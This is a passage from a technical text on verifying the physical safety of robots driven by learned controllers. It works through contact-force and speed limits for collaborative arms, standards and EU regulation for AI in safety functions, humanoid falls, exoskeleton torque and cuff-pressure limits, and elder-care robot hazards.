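| Hand | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Forearm | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Lower leg | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 |
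| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but the permitted speed is lower for the chest. A hand is light and moves away when hit, while the chest hardly moves and has to absorb much more energy. This outweighs the chest's softness, which on its own would permit a higher speed. The lower leg is stiff, and it also counts as heavy because the specification assigns it the weight of the whole body. The face has the lowest permitted speed because its force limit is low and the doubling for impacts doesn't apply to it.

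The arm's effective mass affects the permitted speed far more for some body parts than for others. If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram part instead of a 2-kilogram one, its effective mass rises to 20 kilograms. The permitted speed then falls from 0.58 to 0.49 metres per second for the chest, but only from 1.35 to 1.34 for the hand. The estimate of effective mass is crude. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too cautious, but in some poses the true mass can be higher than the estimate, and the formula then permits too high a speed. A more accurate calculation uses the arm's joint angles and the direction of the impact, and it gives a different mass for every pose.

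### Trapped hands

The formula lets the hand move away, which it can't do if it lies between the gripper and a table. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for clamping by using the lower force limit for sustained pressure but leaves the masses unchanged. An engineer who follows this approach for our arm gets 140 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 0.68 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped hand should count as infinitely heavy, so that *μ* becomes the full mass of the arm:

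*v* = 140 / √(12 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 m/s

This is less than a quarter of the speed from the other calculation. The lower figure is more convincing because a hand on a steel table cannot move away from the arm. But it accounts only for the arm's kinetic energy at contact. If the motors keep pushing after that, the force continues to rise, so the arm also needs a force limit or a reaction that releases the hand.

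Such a reaction can't replace the speed limit. In the spring model, the force on a free hand peaks after a quarter of an oscillation:

*t* = (π/2) × √(0.57 / 75,000) ≈ 0.004 s

An arm would have to detect the contact and respond within four milliseconds to reduce the peak. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments showing that systems that stop on contact react too slowly to reduce it much. For the chest, the peak comes after about 30 milliseconds, which leaves more time.

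The short time also matters for Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's method, which uses the motors to make the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it could move faster. In simulation, their arm moved faster while the calculated values stayed within the limits. But if the motors respond too late, the person feels the arm's real mass. A safety claim for this method would have to cover the sensors, the motors and their delay, while a claim based on a plain speed limit depends on much less.

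### Whose pain the limits describe

A team at the University of Mainz measured the thresholds on 100 healthy adults by pressing a probe against 29 places on the body until the pressure began to hurt. Older recommendations from the German accident insurers also contributed to the limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopts these limits unchanged. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

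The specification sets its pressure limits at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the participants would already have felt pain at the limit. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, from 2022, also found that pain began below the specification's values. The most that people could bear was above those values, and very few participants who went that far had even minor bruises. Blunt contact at the limits is therefore likely to hurt many people but unlikely to injure a healthy adult.

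Most of the evidence concerns slow pressing, although many collisions are impacts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a 2024 clinical trial, notes this gap and reports that the pain threshold for impacts is about twice that for pinching, in line with the specification's factor. But the trial tested only two places on the body.

These limits don't work for sharp tools because harm depends on the contact area as well as the force. The same force on a smaller area produces a higher pressure, and Zanella and colleagues point out that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of about one square centimetre. If a screwdriver tip touches the hand with one square millimetre, the permitted force falls to a hundredth, or 2.8 newtons. The permitted speed falls in the same proportion, from 1.35 metres per second to 1.4 centimetres per second. Even this figure may be too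 high, because the model assumes that tissue compresses and springs back, but a blade cuts it.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a lightweight arm that held screwdrivers, knives and needles. Hamrikova and colleagues describe how the tools cut and pierced soft tissue such as lamb when the arm had no collision detection. The researchers saw no injuries when they limited the arm's force and speed, but they still concluded that arms working with people should use only tools without sharp edges. Part 2 of the standard leads to a similar conclusion because the tool is part of the application, so an assessment of the arm alone doesn't cover it.

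### When a network chooses the motion

With a conventional program, the integrator (the company that installs the robot) knows where the arm will go, so its engineers can find the places where the arm could hit or trap someone and measure the contact force there. According to DGUV, the measuring devices contain springs that may be stiffer or softer than the body part, so testers have to convert the readings. If every reading is below its limit, the evidence covers the whole program because the arm repeats the same motion.

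A learned controller may take a different path each time, so measuring a hundred of its motions shows little about the next one, which may pass closer to the table or arrive elbow first. Engineers therefore have to choose limits that hold for every motion the network could command, and use a safety function to enforce them.

1. Restrict the arm's range with safety-rated position limits, and list every body part that it can still reach.
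2. Calculate the permitted speed for each of these body parts, using the heaviest load and the pose with the highest effective mass. Include trapped hands wherever the arm can come close to a fixed surface.
3. Set the safety-rated speed limit to the lowest of these values. The limit has to apply to the fastest point on the arm, because the elbow can swing out while the gripper hardly moves.
4. Measure contact forces at that speed in the worst poses. Testers should command these poses directly, since the network might not produce them during the test.

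Designing for the worst case makes the arm much slower. Our 12-kilogram arm could cover 60 centimetres in 0.44 seconds if it could touch only free hands, but it would need one second if it could also hit the chest and 4.5 seconds if it could reach the face. Keeping faces out of reach therefore more than quadruples the permitted speed. If workers can bend down over the bench, a position limit on the arm isn't enough, and the cell also needs a transparent screen or a sensor that slows the arm when someone leans in.

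Companies can recover much of the lost speed by combining the two methods, so that the arm moves fast while people are far away and slows to the contact limit as they approach. In the distance example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second would have to begin slowing to 0.58 metres per second when a person is about 0.72 metres away, instead of starting a full stop at 1.05 metres. Alternatively, the safety layer of Thumm and colleagues calculates limits for each motion from the positions of the arm and the person.

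The distance formula also needs worst-case values when a network controls the arm. Stopping takes longer at high speed, with a heavy load or with the arm stretched out. Engineers can measure a fixed program's stopping time at the worst point on its path, but a learned controller requires a measurement at the worst combination of speed, load and pose that the safety functions allow. If engineers use an average stopping time instead, the arm will stop too late in the poses where it is hardest to stop.

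A vision-language-action model raises a further problem because the worker's requests form part of its task program. An integrator may have assessed the arm for handing over plastic housings, and then a worker asks it for a scraper. Speed and position limits do not detect that the arm now holds a blade. The integrator could stock the tool store with only blunt objects, or use a gripper that can pick up objects only from a fixed set of holders. Both restrictions are easier to verify than whether the network obeys an instruction not to pick up sharp objects.

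These force measurements remain valid after the network is retrained. But a new gripper, a heavier workpiece or a different bench changes the application, so the integrator has to repeat the affected part of the assessment.

### Rules for AI in safety functions

The limits discussed so far can come from conventional safety functions, but some companies want a network to detect the worker or decide when to slow down. ISO/IEC (2024), in the technical report TR 5469, note that established standards for functional safety don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report distinguishes three uses:

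- AI performs part of a safety function, for example by detecting a hand.
- A conventional safety function supervises a machine that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function.

TR 5469 shows how to classify these uses by risk and describes safeguards such as redundancy and supervision that keeps the machine within safe limits. It warns that a system that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour its developers tested. But because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements for companies to meet.

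A planned technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to address gaps in existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, says these standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industry to adopt. ISO/IEC deleted the original single document in May 2024, and a version in several parts replaced it. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 3 the examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 ended only on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage normally needs another vote before publication. Manufacturers who want to use AI in a safety function therefore can't rely on a settled method for showing that it is reliable enough.

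From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess the six categories of products listed in the European Parliament's summary. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights are fixed after training, so a cautious manufacturer would ask before choosing that design.

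*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, stopped most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation for occupational risks, explains that the amendment should spare manufacturers a second assessment, but that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

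Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the change from a trade union perspective. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, doesn't brake and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and that workers' protection is therefore uncertain until 2028.

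The criticism is partly justified. General safety requirements for machinery apply during the delay, and the amendment postpones the AI Act's rules for AI in other products to the same date in August 2028, so moving machinery out of the Act did not in itself cause the delay. But the rules for other products are already written, while the Commission still has to write those for machinery. The amendment requires the machinery rules to reflect the Act's articles on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission follows this requirement closely, investigators of a robot accident should have the kind of record that Ståhl and Romani find missing.

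How much of this applies to a learned arm depends on the definition of a safety component. The amended definition includes any component whose purpose is to reduce risks to people or whose failure endangers them. A network that detects hands to stop the arm meets the first condition. A network that only chooses motions has no safety purpose, but it may meet the second if a wrong command could hurt someone. A manufacturer could argue that a verified safety layer prevents such harm. That argument is plausible but untested, and it gives companies a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety function separate from the network.

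### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An arm on a bench has brakes, so cutting the power usually leaves it in a safe state. But a walking robot falls without power because its motors must constantly correct its balance. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks falling as the most important safety concern with humanoid robots and finds that existing standards, including ISO 10218, don't fully address it. In 2025, ISO was starting work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay stable.

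Contact limits offer little protection against a fall. Suppose a robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor:

energy of the fall = 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 J  
energy in the chest tissue at the contact limit = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 J

Only part of the energy would reach a person underneath, but even one per cent of it would be almost four times the limit. The robot therefore has to keep its balance or reach a stable posture before anyone is close enough for it to fall on them.

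In September 2026, the US company Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without the barriers that earlier models required. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot should stay in place when its power is off. However, if a robot 1.8 metres tall takes two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. With another 1.8 metres allowed in case it falls, the robot would have to start sitting when the person is still five metres away, which is impractical in a busy warehouse. Standing still is quicker, but the robot must then keep balancing beside the person.

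A walking robot has to keep its balance even when standing still, so balance control is part of its safety function. With an arm on a bench, engineers can leave the network out of the safety function and let conventional electronics stop the motors. If a network balances a walking robot, they can't switch the network off when something goes wrong, and they have to show that it keeps the robot upright after a push, on a wet floor or with a shifting load. A conventional backup controller could take over, but it would have to steady a robot that may already be falling.

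Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 3/65,000, or about 4.6 failures per 100,000 hours. That corresponds to performance level a, the lowest of the five. Agility's earlier robots also worked behind barriers, so these hours are weak evidence of how reliably Digit 5 detects a person and stops or sits down in time.

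## Verifying rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons

A rehabilitation robot holds the patient for the whole session, so engineers have to show that the forces it deliberately applies stay within what the patient's body can bear, rather than that it stops before contact. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) reviews how developers can test this before the first patient uses the robot.

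### What attachment changes

An exoskeleton's torque reaches the patient's joint as soon as the motor produces it. This leaves a safety layer less time to stop a wrong command than it has with a factory arm, which usually has to cross some distance before it hurts anyone. The patient may also have a stiff joint, weak bone or sudden muscle spasms, and may feel no pain as a warning.

The pain limits for factory arms cover brief, accidental contact with healthy adults, so they don't apply to rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons. According to Bessler and colleagues, steady pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful within minutes. Pressure all the way around a limb causes problems at about a twentieth of the pain threshold for pressure at a single point. Healthy people start to feel pain from a cuff at 16 to 34 kilopascals, and people with chronic pain at 10 to 18.

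Even a weak motor can reach these values. Suppose it applies 15 newton metres (N m) through a cuff 0.3 metres from the joint, and the cuff presses on 50 square centimetres of skin:

force = 15 / 0.3 = 50 N  
average pressure = 50 / 0.005 = 10,000 Pa = 10 kPa

A tighter strap adds to the pressure on the skin, and the pressure is higher at the edges of the cuff and over bones. A torque limit alone therefore doesn't establish that the skin is safe.

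### A safe state for someone who is standing

Switching off the motors is safe for a healthy wearer, who then simply carries some extra weight. A paralysed patient's knees would buckle. Suppose the body and device above the knees weigh 70 kilograms and their centre of gravity is 10 centimetres behind the knee joints:

torque to hold the patient up = 70 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 69 N m, or 34 N m per knee

Locking the knees keeps a patient upright when both feet are on the ground. But in the middle of a step, a locked leg may catch on the floor, and a spasm against a locked joint loads the bone. Bessler and colleagues mention another option, the "graceful collapse", which reduces the risk of injury when the power fails. To lower the patient slowly, the joints have to resist bending without a battery. Some motors can do this if the electronics short-circuit their windings, which makes a turning motor brake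 itself.

The specification should therefore name a safe state for each situation. For a seated patient, the machine can power off. For a patient standing on both feet, it can hold the knees and then help the patient sit down. In the middle of a step, the machine first has to put the foot on the ground, so a controller must keep working for a few tenths of a second after the fault. If the fault is in the network, a separate controller has to do this.

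Some of the protection comes from people and equipment outside the robot. The ABLE exoskeleton trial reported in *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* (Wright, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) required every patient to use crutches or another walking aid under the supervision of a trained therapist. Such a trial doesn't support claims about walking alone at home.

### Properties and the joint-limit calculation

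| Quantity | Example of a property | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | The knee never bends past the angle set by the therapist | Angle sensor in the joint |
| Speed | The joint can always stop before that angle | Angle sensor, braking tests |
| Torque | The motor never exceeds its cap or reverses too abruptly | Torque sensor or motor current |
| Cuff force | Pressure and friction stay below the limits for the patient's skin | Sensors under the cuff |
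| Alignment | Forces inside the joint stay below a limit at the worst permitted fit | Dummy limb with a force sensor |
| Balance | The centre of pressure stays within the stable area of the foot | Sensors in the soles |

The centre of pressure is the point where the ground's push on the foot effectively acts. *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* uses it to assess a learned controller, but only in simulation and with a human model whose muscles stay passive. A patient on crutches gets much of their support from them, so a safety property based on the centre of pressure would need to include the forces on the crutches.

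A safety layer can enforce the limits on range, speed and torque whatever the network commands. To set the speed limit, engineers calculate how fast a joint may move when it is close to the end of its range. Suppose a knee has 10 degrees left, or 0.175 radians, and the motor can slow it at 20 rad/s². If braking starts at once:

*v* = √(2 × 20 × 0.175) ≈ 2.6 rad/s

If the system needs 50 milliseconds to detect the danger, the knee keeps turning at full speed during that time:

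0.05 *v* + *v*² / (2 × 20) = 0.175, so *v* ≈ 1.8 rad/s

This result still assumes that the patient's muscles don't interfere and that the network doesn't push the wrong way in the meantime.

| Situation | Highest safe speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| Braking starts at once | 2.6 |
| 50 ms delay | 1.8 |
| 50 ms delay, and a spasm halves the braking | 1.4 |
| 50 ms delay, during which a wrong command accelerates the knee at 20 rad/s² | 1.0 |

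The last row is the right starting point for a learned controller because nobody can rule out a wrong command. A spasm during such a command would lower the limit further.

The calculation also depends on the range limit the therapist sets. At 1.8 rad/s, the knee turns 5.2 degrees before braking begins. If the patient's actual range ends 5 degrees before that limit, the knee reaches the end of its range at full speed. Stiffness can vary from day to day, so therapists should measure the range before a session instead of copying it from the patient's file.

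### Tests with dummies and their gaps

The EU-funded project COVR developed tests for what it calls safety skills. A safety skill is a robot's ability to reduce a particular risk, whatever technology it uses. Bessler and colleagues select four of these skills for rehabilitation robots and recommend testing them on dummies.

To check the limit on joint range, testers attach a dummy weight and move the joint back and forth at its highest speed while a separate sensor records the angle. If the robot holds only a hand or foot, they also command it to positions outside the permitted space. To check the forces under cuffs, they place thin sensors between the cuff and artificial skin, or fasten pig skin to the dummy and examine it for damage afterwards. To check alignment, they strap in a dummy limb with a force sensor inside, deliberately misalign it and move the joint. In the fourth test, they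 measure collisions with therapists and bystanders, much as in a factory.

Testers can run the range test with ordinary equipment and a clear pass mark, but they lack reliable limits for the forces under the cuffs. The studies of cuff pressure during standing and walking lasted only 60 seconds. The friction limits come from tests on pig skin under a steel plate and cover up to 23 minutes, whereas Wright and colleagues planned at least 30 minutes of therapy per session. Sensor readings also drift, and even thin sensors can leave marks on the skin.

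Alignment is even harder to verify, because nobody can measure the force inside a living patient's knee and there is no accepted limit for it. A human knee's axis shifts as the knee bends, while an exoskeleton usually has a simple hinge. If the test dummy also has a simple hinge, it fits the robot better than a patient would, so the test underestimates the force.

None of the four skills covers falls. The tests are also designed for a robot that performs a set movement, but a learned controller reacts to the wearer. If the robot is strapped to a passive dummy, the controller receives readings that no walking person would produce. Testers could use a motorised dummy that replays recorded steps, or they could bypass the network and command the highest torque and speed that the safety layer permits. Peak forces measured with the network bypassed remain valid for any network subject to the same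 limits.

### Learned exoskeleton controllers

Two studies in *Nature* in 2024 showed that a network can assist many kinds of movement without manual tuning. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a hip controller entirely in simulation, with a virtual person driven by 208 muscles. Training took eight hours and used ten seconds of one person's recorded motion for each activity. On the real device, the network received only the angle and speed of each thigh. It reduced wearers' energy use by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in climbing stairs, with eight able-bodied people in each test.

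Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024), in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, trained a network on recordings of 15 healthy people to estimate the torque that the wearer's own hips and knees produce. The exoskeleton then adds 20% of that torque at the hip and 15% at the knee. In tests with ten people and 28 activities, the spread of the hip errors (one standard deviation) was 7.8% of the full range of the torque. For a 75-kilogram person with a range of 3 N m per kilogram, this means:

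error in the exoskeleton's torque = 0.078 × 225 × 0.2 ≈ 3.5 N m

Such an error is unlikely to hurt a healthy adult. But Molinaro and colleagues calculated it by comparing only the sizes of the estimated and true torques, so an estimate of the right size in the wrong direction counts as perfect. Their other accuracy measures would reveal frequent reversals, but probably not a rare one. They acknowledge that the network could produce large errors, and they limit the harm by capping motor torque at 15 N m. They also delay the hip assistance by 100 milliseconds, because this helps the wearer more. A safety layer has to check the command after this delay. Otherwise, it will check the command against a movement that is already over when the motors apply the torque.

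Luo and colleagues' device can apply up to 18 N m of torque. If the wearer's hip range differs from the reference motion by more than 50%, the controller sets the assistance to zero. The device worked against the wearer for 0.04 to 0.08 seconds at a time, because sensors on soft straps don't follow the thigh exactly. This opposing work made up about 3.5% of the work the device delivered.

More recent controllers have safeguards with a mathematical basis. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, describe an elbow exoskeleton that acts like a spring between the arm and a target position. The network chooses both the target and the stiffness. If the stiffness rises while the spring is stretched, the motor adds energy to the movement, which can make the arm swing. The researchers therefore limit how fast the stiffness *K* may rise:

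rate of change of *K* ≤ 2 (*D*/*M*) *K*

Here *D* is the damping and *M* the inertia that the controller imitates. They prove that the arm then settles at its target, but the proof assumes that the wearer applies no torque, so it doesn't cover a spasm. It also doesn't limit the force on the arm. If the network picks a target beyond the patient's range of motion, a stable controller will steadily pull the arm towards it. The limit also allows the stiffness to change quickly. With *D*/*M* = 5 per second, it could double in 0.07 seconds.

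Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, limit energy instead. Their arm exoskeleton keeps an account called an energy tank, and the controller follows the network's torque fully only while the tank has energy left. This makes the device passive, meaning that it can't give the wearer more energy than it has received and stored. A separate network detects unusual interaction and adjusts the assistance. In tests with five people, the assistance reduced muscle activity by up to 48%. An energy limit can prevent growing oscillations, but it needs a torque limit beside it. The torque that an energy *E* can produce against a joint of stiffness *k* is:

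torque = √(2 *E* *k*)

The same energy loads a patient's joint more when the joint is stiffer. One joule produces a torque of 10 N m in a joint with a stiffness of 50 N m/rad, and 20 N m in a joint four times as stiff.

Exoskeleton networks are often small enough for the proof tools that fail on vision-language-action models. Luo and colleagues' controller has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026) uses three layers of 64. Engineers could prove, for example, that a one-degree change in the measured thigh angle never changes the torque by more than 2 N m. A proof about the patient's movement would also need a model of the patient. The simulation in *Exoskeleton Control* assumes that the robot's joints are rigidly aligned with the wearer's, so it leaves out misalignment. Luo and colleagues instead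 model the straps as springs and dampers.

### From healthy wearers to patients

Luo and colleagues state that their controller is "not directly applicable" to people with gait impairments. The University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* reports early tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy. An earlier paper, *Model-based control for exoskeletons with series elastic actuators evaluated on sit-to-stand movements*, noted that its network, which decides when to help someone stand up, needs retraining if elderly or disabled users move very differently.

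A torque cap works on any wearer, although a patient may need a lower one. Safeguards that rely on a healthy body may fail for patients. If the reference hip motion covers 40 degrees, Luo and colleagues' rule would switch off assistance for a patient who manages less than 20, even though that patient probably needs it. A patient who depends on the motors to stand also can't safely take over when assistance drops to zero.

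A wearer's comfort may also be an unreliable guide to safety. In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a network to time the exoskeleton's assistance, then let wearers choose its strength by comparing pairs of settings. The method worked with six able-bodied people, but a patient with little feeling in the legs might choose a setting that damages the skin.

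Some researchers build the impairment into the training. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) simulates people with muscle weakness as well as healthy users. Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance*, imitate weakness, stiffness and abnormal coordination after a stroke. Their network outputs a number *β* between 0 and 1 that places the target between the patient's usual joint angle and a healthy one:

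target = patient's angle + *β* × (healthy angle − patient's angle)

If the patient's knee bends 30 degrees at one point in the step and a healthy knee bends 60, then *β* = 0.5 gives a target of 45 degrees. Ou and colleagues call the range between the two angles a "safe corridor". But if shortened muscles stop this patient's knee at 40 degrees, most of the corridor is unsafe. The upper end of the corridor should be the patient's measured limit wherever that is lower than the healthy angle. The researchers tested the method on recordings of 50 stroke survivors. None of them wore a device that it controlled, so the study shows how well the network fits patients' gait but not how patients respond to its control.

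Tests on the physical device remain necessary even when the wearers are healthy. *A Multi-Layer Sim-to-Real Framework for Gaze-Driven Assistive Neck Exoskeletons* (2026) warns that a controller that does well in virtual reality may not do well on the robot, and therefore repeats its comparison of controllers on a real neck brace.

### The medical-device route

A rehabilitation robot for patients is normally a medical device. Manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which requires them to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, weigh the remaining risks against the medical benefit and keep collecting data after sale. IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019, adds requirements for robots that move or support a patient's body. In the EU, according to Bessler and colleagues, manufacturers must also support medical claims with clinical data, and a device that is also a machine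 must meet the relevant safety requirements of machinery law.

ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026) explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It covers a learned controller that uses a small network to turn thigh angles into torque, but not an exoskeleton that takes spoken requests through a large language model. It may also exclude a diffusion policy, since that generates its movements. Manufacturers of excluded devices still have to manage the risks under ISO 14971, but with less guidance.

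A clinical trial tests what dummies can't represent, such as spasms, fatigue and fear of falling. It also helps define the operating domain, because its results apply only to patients like those who took part. Wright and colleagues excluded people who had had a fragility fracture in a leg in the previous two years, had five or more risk factors for such fractures, or couldn't tolerate standing for 30 minutes. They also excluded people whose legs were rigid from spasticity or whose joints didn't move far enough for the device. A hospital that uses the exoskeleton with any of these patients is using it outside the conditions of the trial.

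Trials of this size can't measure rare injuries. The 24 participants completed 242 sessions with eight device-related events, all pain or skin lesions. None had a fracture, so the exact zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 12% for the share of patients who would have one. To rule out the usual estimate of 3.4%, a trial would need about 90 patients without a fracture. Manufacturers therefore need to keep counting injuries after the devices are sold.

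In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a network in advance. The application includes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected effect on benefits and risks. A later update that follows the plan doesn't need a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining a hip controller on more walking data from the same kind of patients, under the same torque cap. Extending a controller from people with spinal cord injuries to stroke survivors would probably need a new application, because it changes whom the device is for.

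### What to verify again after a change

Approval in advance removes paperwork but not the tests. Which evidence remains valid depends on what has changed.

| Evidence | After retraining the network | With a different patient |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on range, speed and torque outside the network | Remains valid | Enter new limits and check them |
| Cuff forces at the highest permitted torque | Peak values remain valid; repeat tests of long or frequent loading | Check the fit and the skin |
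| Proofs about the network | Repeat | Remain valid |
| Tests of timing and balance | Repeat | Repeat if the patient's body or gait is outside the tested range |
| Clinical trial | Valid only if tests show comparable behaviour | Valid only if the patient meets the trial's criteria |

Cuff forces are listed with two conditions because a new network can stay under the same torque cap and still make the cuff press more often or for longer, which can affect the skin.

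Personalisation makes re-verification routine. In Li and colleagues' method, the network stays fixed and only two numbers change between wearers, the strength of assistance for bending the hip and for straightening it. Engineers can test the whole permitted range in advance. Ou and colleagues retrain the network's output layers for each patient, so every patient gets an untested network. A verification tool could repeat the proofs for each of these small networks, but tests with people can't be repeated for every adjustment. The limits outside the network therefore have to be strict enough to protect a patient if the network is badly adapted.

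Even when the software stays the same, patients may regain strength and push harder against the machine, or their joints may stiffen and reduce their range of motion. Therapists should therefore repeat, at fixed intervals, the measurements used to set the limits. They should also repeat them after any fall, new pain or change in medication that affects spasticity.

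## Verifying elder-care robots

In a rehabilitation clinic, a therapist screens the patient, sets the machine's limits and stands by. An elder-care robot may have to work with someone just as frail in a private home, without any of these safeguards. Its tasks range from bringing a glass of water to lifting a person out of bed. The hazards of these tasks have little in common, so each task needs its own safety properties to verify.

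### Tasks, hazards and current systems

| Task | Typical harm | What a sudden stop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and companionship | Knocking someone over, spilling a hot drink | Leave an obstacle in a dark hallway |
| Walking support | Rolling away, failing to catch a fall | Throw the user forwards |
| Feeding | A fork in the eye or throat, choking | Leave the fork in the mouth |
| Dressing | Pulling on a stiff shoulder | Leave an arm caught in the sleeve |
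| Lifting | Dropping or crushing the person | Leave the person in mid-air or topple the robot |

Companion devices have moved furthest beyond the laboratory. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* mentions ElliQ, a tabletop device that talks to older adults and gives them reminders. It has few physical properties to verify because it doesn't carry or hold anyone. Humanoid robots could one day fetch things. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids for 2025, but most of their current uses are specialised. Many also need a remote human operator, so a safety claim has to cover what happens if the connection is lost.

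*A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) describes a machine for helping patients stand up in hospitals and care centres. Staff can adjust its force controller to each patient.

Feeding robots are already on sale. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) reports a trial of a new utensil on one of them, the tabletop arm Obi, with four care-home residents who had limited mobility. Research systems with more autonomy mostly stay in laboratories, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), although one has worked in homes, offices and cafeterias. Another, FEAST, uses a large language model to change the robot's plan to suit the user's wishes. Nobody tested these changed plans before delivery, so the software should check each one against fixed rules before the robot follows it.

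Learned controllers for dressing and lifting people are still at the research stage. *CART-MPC* (2025) describes moving people between bed and wheelchair as one of the less explored care tasks and reports a large gap between what people need and what robots offer.

### Why homes and frail users make verification harder

Frail people can come to harm from contact that a factory worker would hardly notice. The contact limits for factory arms come from the pain thresholds of healthy adults and don't account for falls. Suppose a fetching robot leans against the chest of a 60-kilogram person who can't step back in time. The person tips over once their weight has shifted five centimetres backwards, and the robot pushes at a height of 1.2 metres:

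force that tips the person over = 60 × 9.8 × 0.05 / 1.2 ≈ 25 N

The factory limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons, which is based on pain. Near an unsteady person, the limit on how hard a robot can push has to be based on balance instead.

Walking support also has to be fast. If someone's centre of gravity is 0.9 metres above the floor and they fall like a rigid pole, their lean grows from 5 to 20 degrees in:

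*t* = √(0.9 / 9.8) × arcosh(20/5) ≈ 0.6 s

A large network that commits to movements for up to two seconds can't react in time to catch a falling person, so a faster controller or a mechanical support has to do it. Whichever is used also has to brake gently, because a walking frame that locks its wheels at full speed can pitch the user over the handles.

Some users can't react to danger or don't understand it. Someone lying in bed can't dodge even a slow arm, so for frequent tasks that could cause permanent injury, a low speed no longer justifies performance level d instead of e. A person with dementia may ignore a warning, grab the arm or fail to say that something hurts. A safety analysis therefore shouldn't rely on the user to stop the robot.

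Loughborough University also points to children, pets and untrained users. A visitor trying to help may press the emergency stop while the robot is holding someone in the air. The button must then start a controlled lowering instead of cutting the power.

Homes differ in their rugs, lighting, door widths and bed heights. If a fault depends on the home, such as a mirror that confuses the camera, a thousand runs in one home amount to a single test. Testers would need 59 randomly chosen homes without a dangerous event to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of homes have such a fault:

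0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Even then, 500 homes out of 10,000 could be dangerous. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by sending an installer to check that each home is within the operating domain and refuse those that aren't. The check is valid only until someone moves the furniture, so the robot must be able to detect such changes.

### Learned dressing and feeding with people

In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to pull a sleeve over a person's arm. They first trained it in simulation on still arms, because the simulator couldn't reliably model cloth on a moving arm. They then retrained it on recordings of 192 real trials with eight people, adding force readings to its inputs.

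In the final study, 12 people aged 21 to 39 made large arm movements meant to represent tremors, spasticity and changes of posture. Of the 264 trials, 168 used the new network, and in those the robot covered an average of 85% of the arm's length. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate. A trial ended early if the participant asked to stop or the force exceeded 18 newtons, about the weight of 1.8 kilograms.

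The person can feel more than 18 newtons, because that is only the force at which the robot begins to react. Suppose the sleeve has caught on the elbow and stretches like a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. If the person pulls away at 0.5 metres per second and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the force reaches:

18 + 300 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 48 N

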